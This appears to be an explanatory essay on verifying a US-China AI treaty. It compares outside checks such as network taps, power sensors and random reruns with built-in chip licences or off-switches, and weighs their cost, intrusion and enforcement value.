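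4. In this group, A's computers and B's computers separately check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the work and judge whether the treaty allowed it.
5. If they agree, a very short result goes to both governments. If they disagree, nothing leaves the facility and an investigation begins.

Each country needs to trust only its own computers. The parts that both must inspect are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that copies a signal. B's confidential data never leave its building, which may make this arrangement easier to accept than a shared data centre elsewhere.

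Random checks suit this system because a state cheating in secret has to escape detection every time. If one job in 10,000 were forbidden, a random sample of 30,000 jobs would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so B would have to keep its cheating extremely small.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. It should work with existing AI chips and take weeks or months to install. These are still targets, and Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and asks experts to correct it. A rerun gives exactly the same answer only if the machines do their arithmetic in the same order each time, which ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee, so B might have to change a lot of software and accept slower computing. The system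 also requires constant physical security, including a record of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch.

A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn its normal faults and agreeing in advance on an investigation that ends in a clear finding of error or malice. B's engineers would have to answer many awkward questions under such a procedure, but their machines could keep running in the meantime.

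Some Chinese and American researchers are now working on these questions together. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by twelve authors from the two countries and elsewhere. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the names, oversight presumably includes inspections and audits, and proof includes cryptographic evidence. Infrastructure would probably include an override channel in a chip, along with monitoring equipment in a data centre. Shih, Song and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and expect practical arrangements to need more research, testing and discussions with governments and industry. They also look at how the two countries might develop verification technology that both trust. The paper is far from an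 official agreement, but it suggests that joint research could begin before anyone has settled who would control an override channel.

### Built-in and outside checks compared

| | Built-in channel | Taps, sensors and reruns | Inspectors, staff and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Some chips can sign reports, but not securely enough for use against a state | Early tests and designs, some of which would work with existing chips | Available now |
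| Intrusion | Few visits, but a way into every chip | Foreign equipment and strict physical security in the data centre | Foreign visitors, questions to staff and spying |
| Dependence on the chip maker | High | Low | None |
| Speed of detection | Minutes or hours, if reports are frequent and true | Seconds for some sensors, longer for reruns | Days to months |
| Ability to stop chips | Yes, if the channel includes a switch or licence | None | Only with the host's cooperation |

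Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give the most complete view of what a chip is doing, with the smallest margin of error. A sensor on the power supply can show that a chip is probably training a model, but the chip itself could record which program it ran. If two governments trusted the chips, they would need far fewer people and devices in each other's data centres.

Built-in channels require states to trust the chips, however, which is difficult, and outside checks are much stronger on this point. China could build its own sensors and network taps for use on American chips, and the United States could do the same for Huawei's, so neither would have to believe what the other's manufacturers said about their products. Baker and colleagues also point out that states might have to replace insecure AI chips before they could rely on built-in features, but could fit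 some outside devices to the chips they already have. The strongest network taps would still need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

Intrusion is harder to compare, because the two approaches expose the host to different risks. Cankaya's system would bring foreign equipment, constant monitoring of who enters and occasional inspections into a sensitive building, and a government might refuse that. But the host could see the equipment, copy everything it sent and remove it if relations broke down. A channel inside the chip would need less foreign equipment, but the host would find it much harder to know what the channel could do and could not easily remove it. A government might therefore prefer the chip if its main worry was spying, but would probably prefer the outside equipment if it feared a hidden switch.

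### Adding a switch to an outside system

Suppose the outside checks work, and A's sensors show within seconds that B's declared chips have started a forbidden run. If a company began the run without permission, B's government can cut the power while A's inspectors watch, and a remote switch would save a few minutes at most. The switch becomes valuable when B's government is behind the run, expels the inspectors and carries on. Without the switch, A would have good reason to think B is cheating but no peaceful way to stop the chips directly.

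How much the switch helps in that case depends mostly on how long the run takes. At the example's cap, a one-day licence would interrupt the run. With a limit of 10^27 operations, B's declared chips would need more than nine months, so A would have time to impose sanctions, organise its allies or resume its own training. The switch would then be useful but not essential. With MIRI's much lower limit, B would probably finish before the licence lapsed. The switch would therefore make the most difference for runs that continue past the next renewal but would finish before diplomacy could work.

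The outside system would also make the switch more trustworthy. Chips that are off can't report that they have stopped, but A's power meters and cameras could confirm the shutdown for as long as B left them in place. The same meters would help A show other governments that it had acted on evidence.

In return, the two countries would take on the risks of theft and extortion that come with any switch. They would also have to wait for new chips, because nobody has a way to fit existing ones with a lock that would withstand an attack by a state. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In an agreement between two rivals, that requirement would let the suspected country veto enforcement against itself.

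A treaty could begin without a built-in off switch. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would then let the data centres reopen. This seems right for declared sites, because inspectors can already confirm that a building has no power but can't yet confirm what running chips are doing. Proving that chips are doing permitted work is therefore a more urgent research problem than remote shutdown.

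A switch could also make hidden chips more common, because declaring a chip would let A stop it rather than only watch it, as under outside checks alone. Even if B did not intend to train a forbidden model, it might keep 10,000 chips off the register to keep its hospitals and air defences running in a crisis. If A discovered them, it could not reliably tell this precaution from cheating. The two countries could reduce the temptation by letting B declare a reserve of 10,000 chips that had no switch but stayed under A's sensors. The reserve would need about 29 days to reach the cap, which would give A several weeks to respond after the first alarm.
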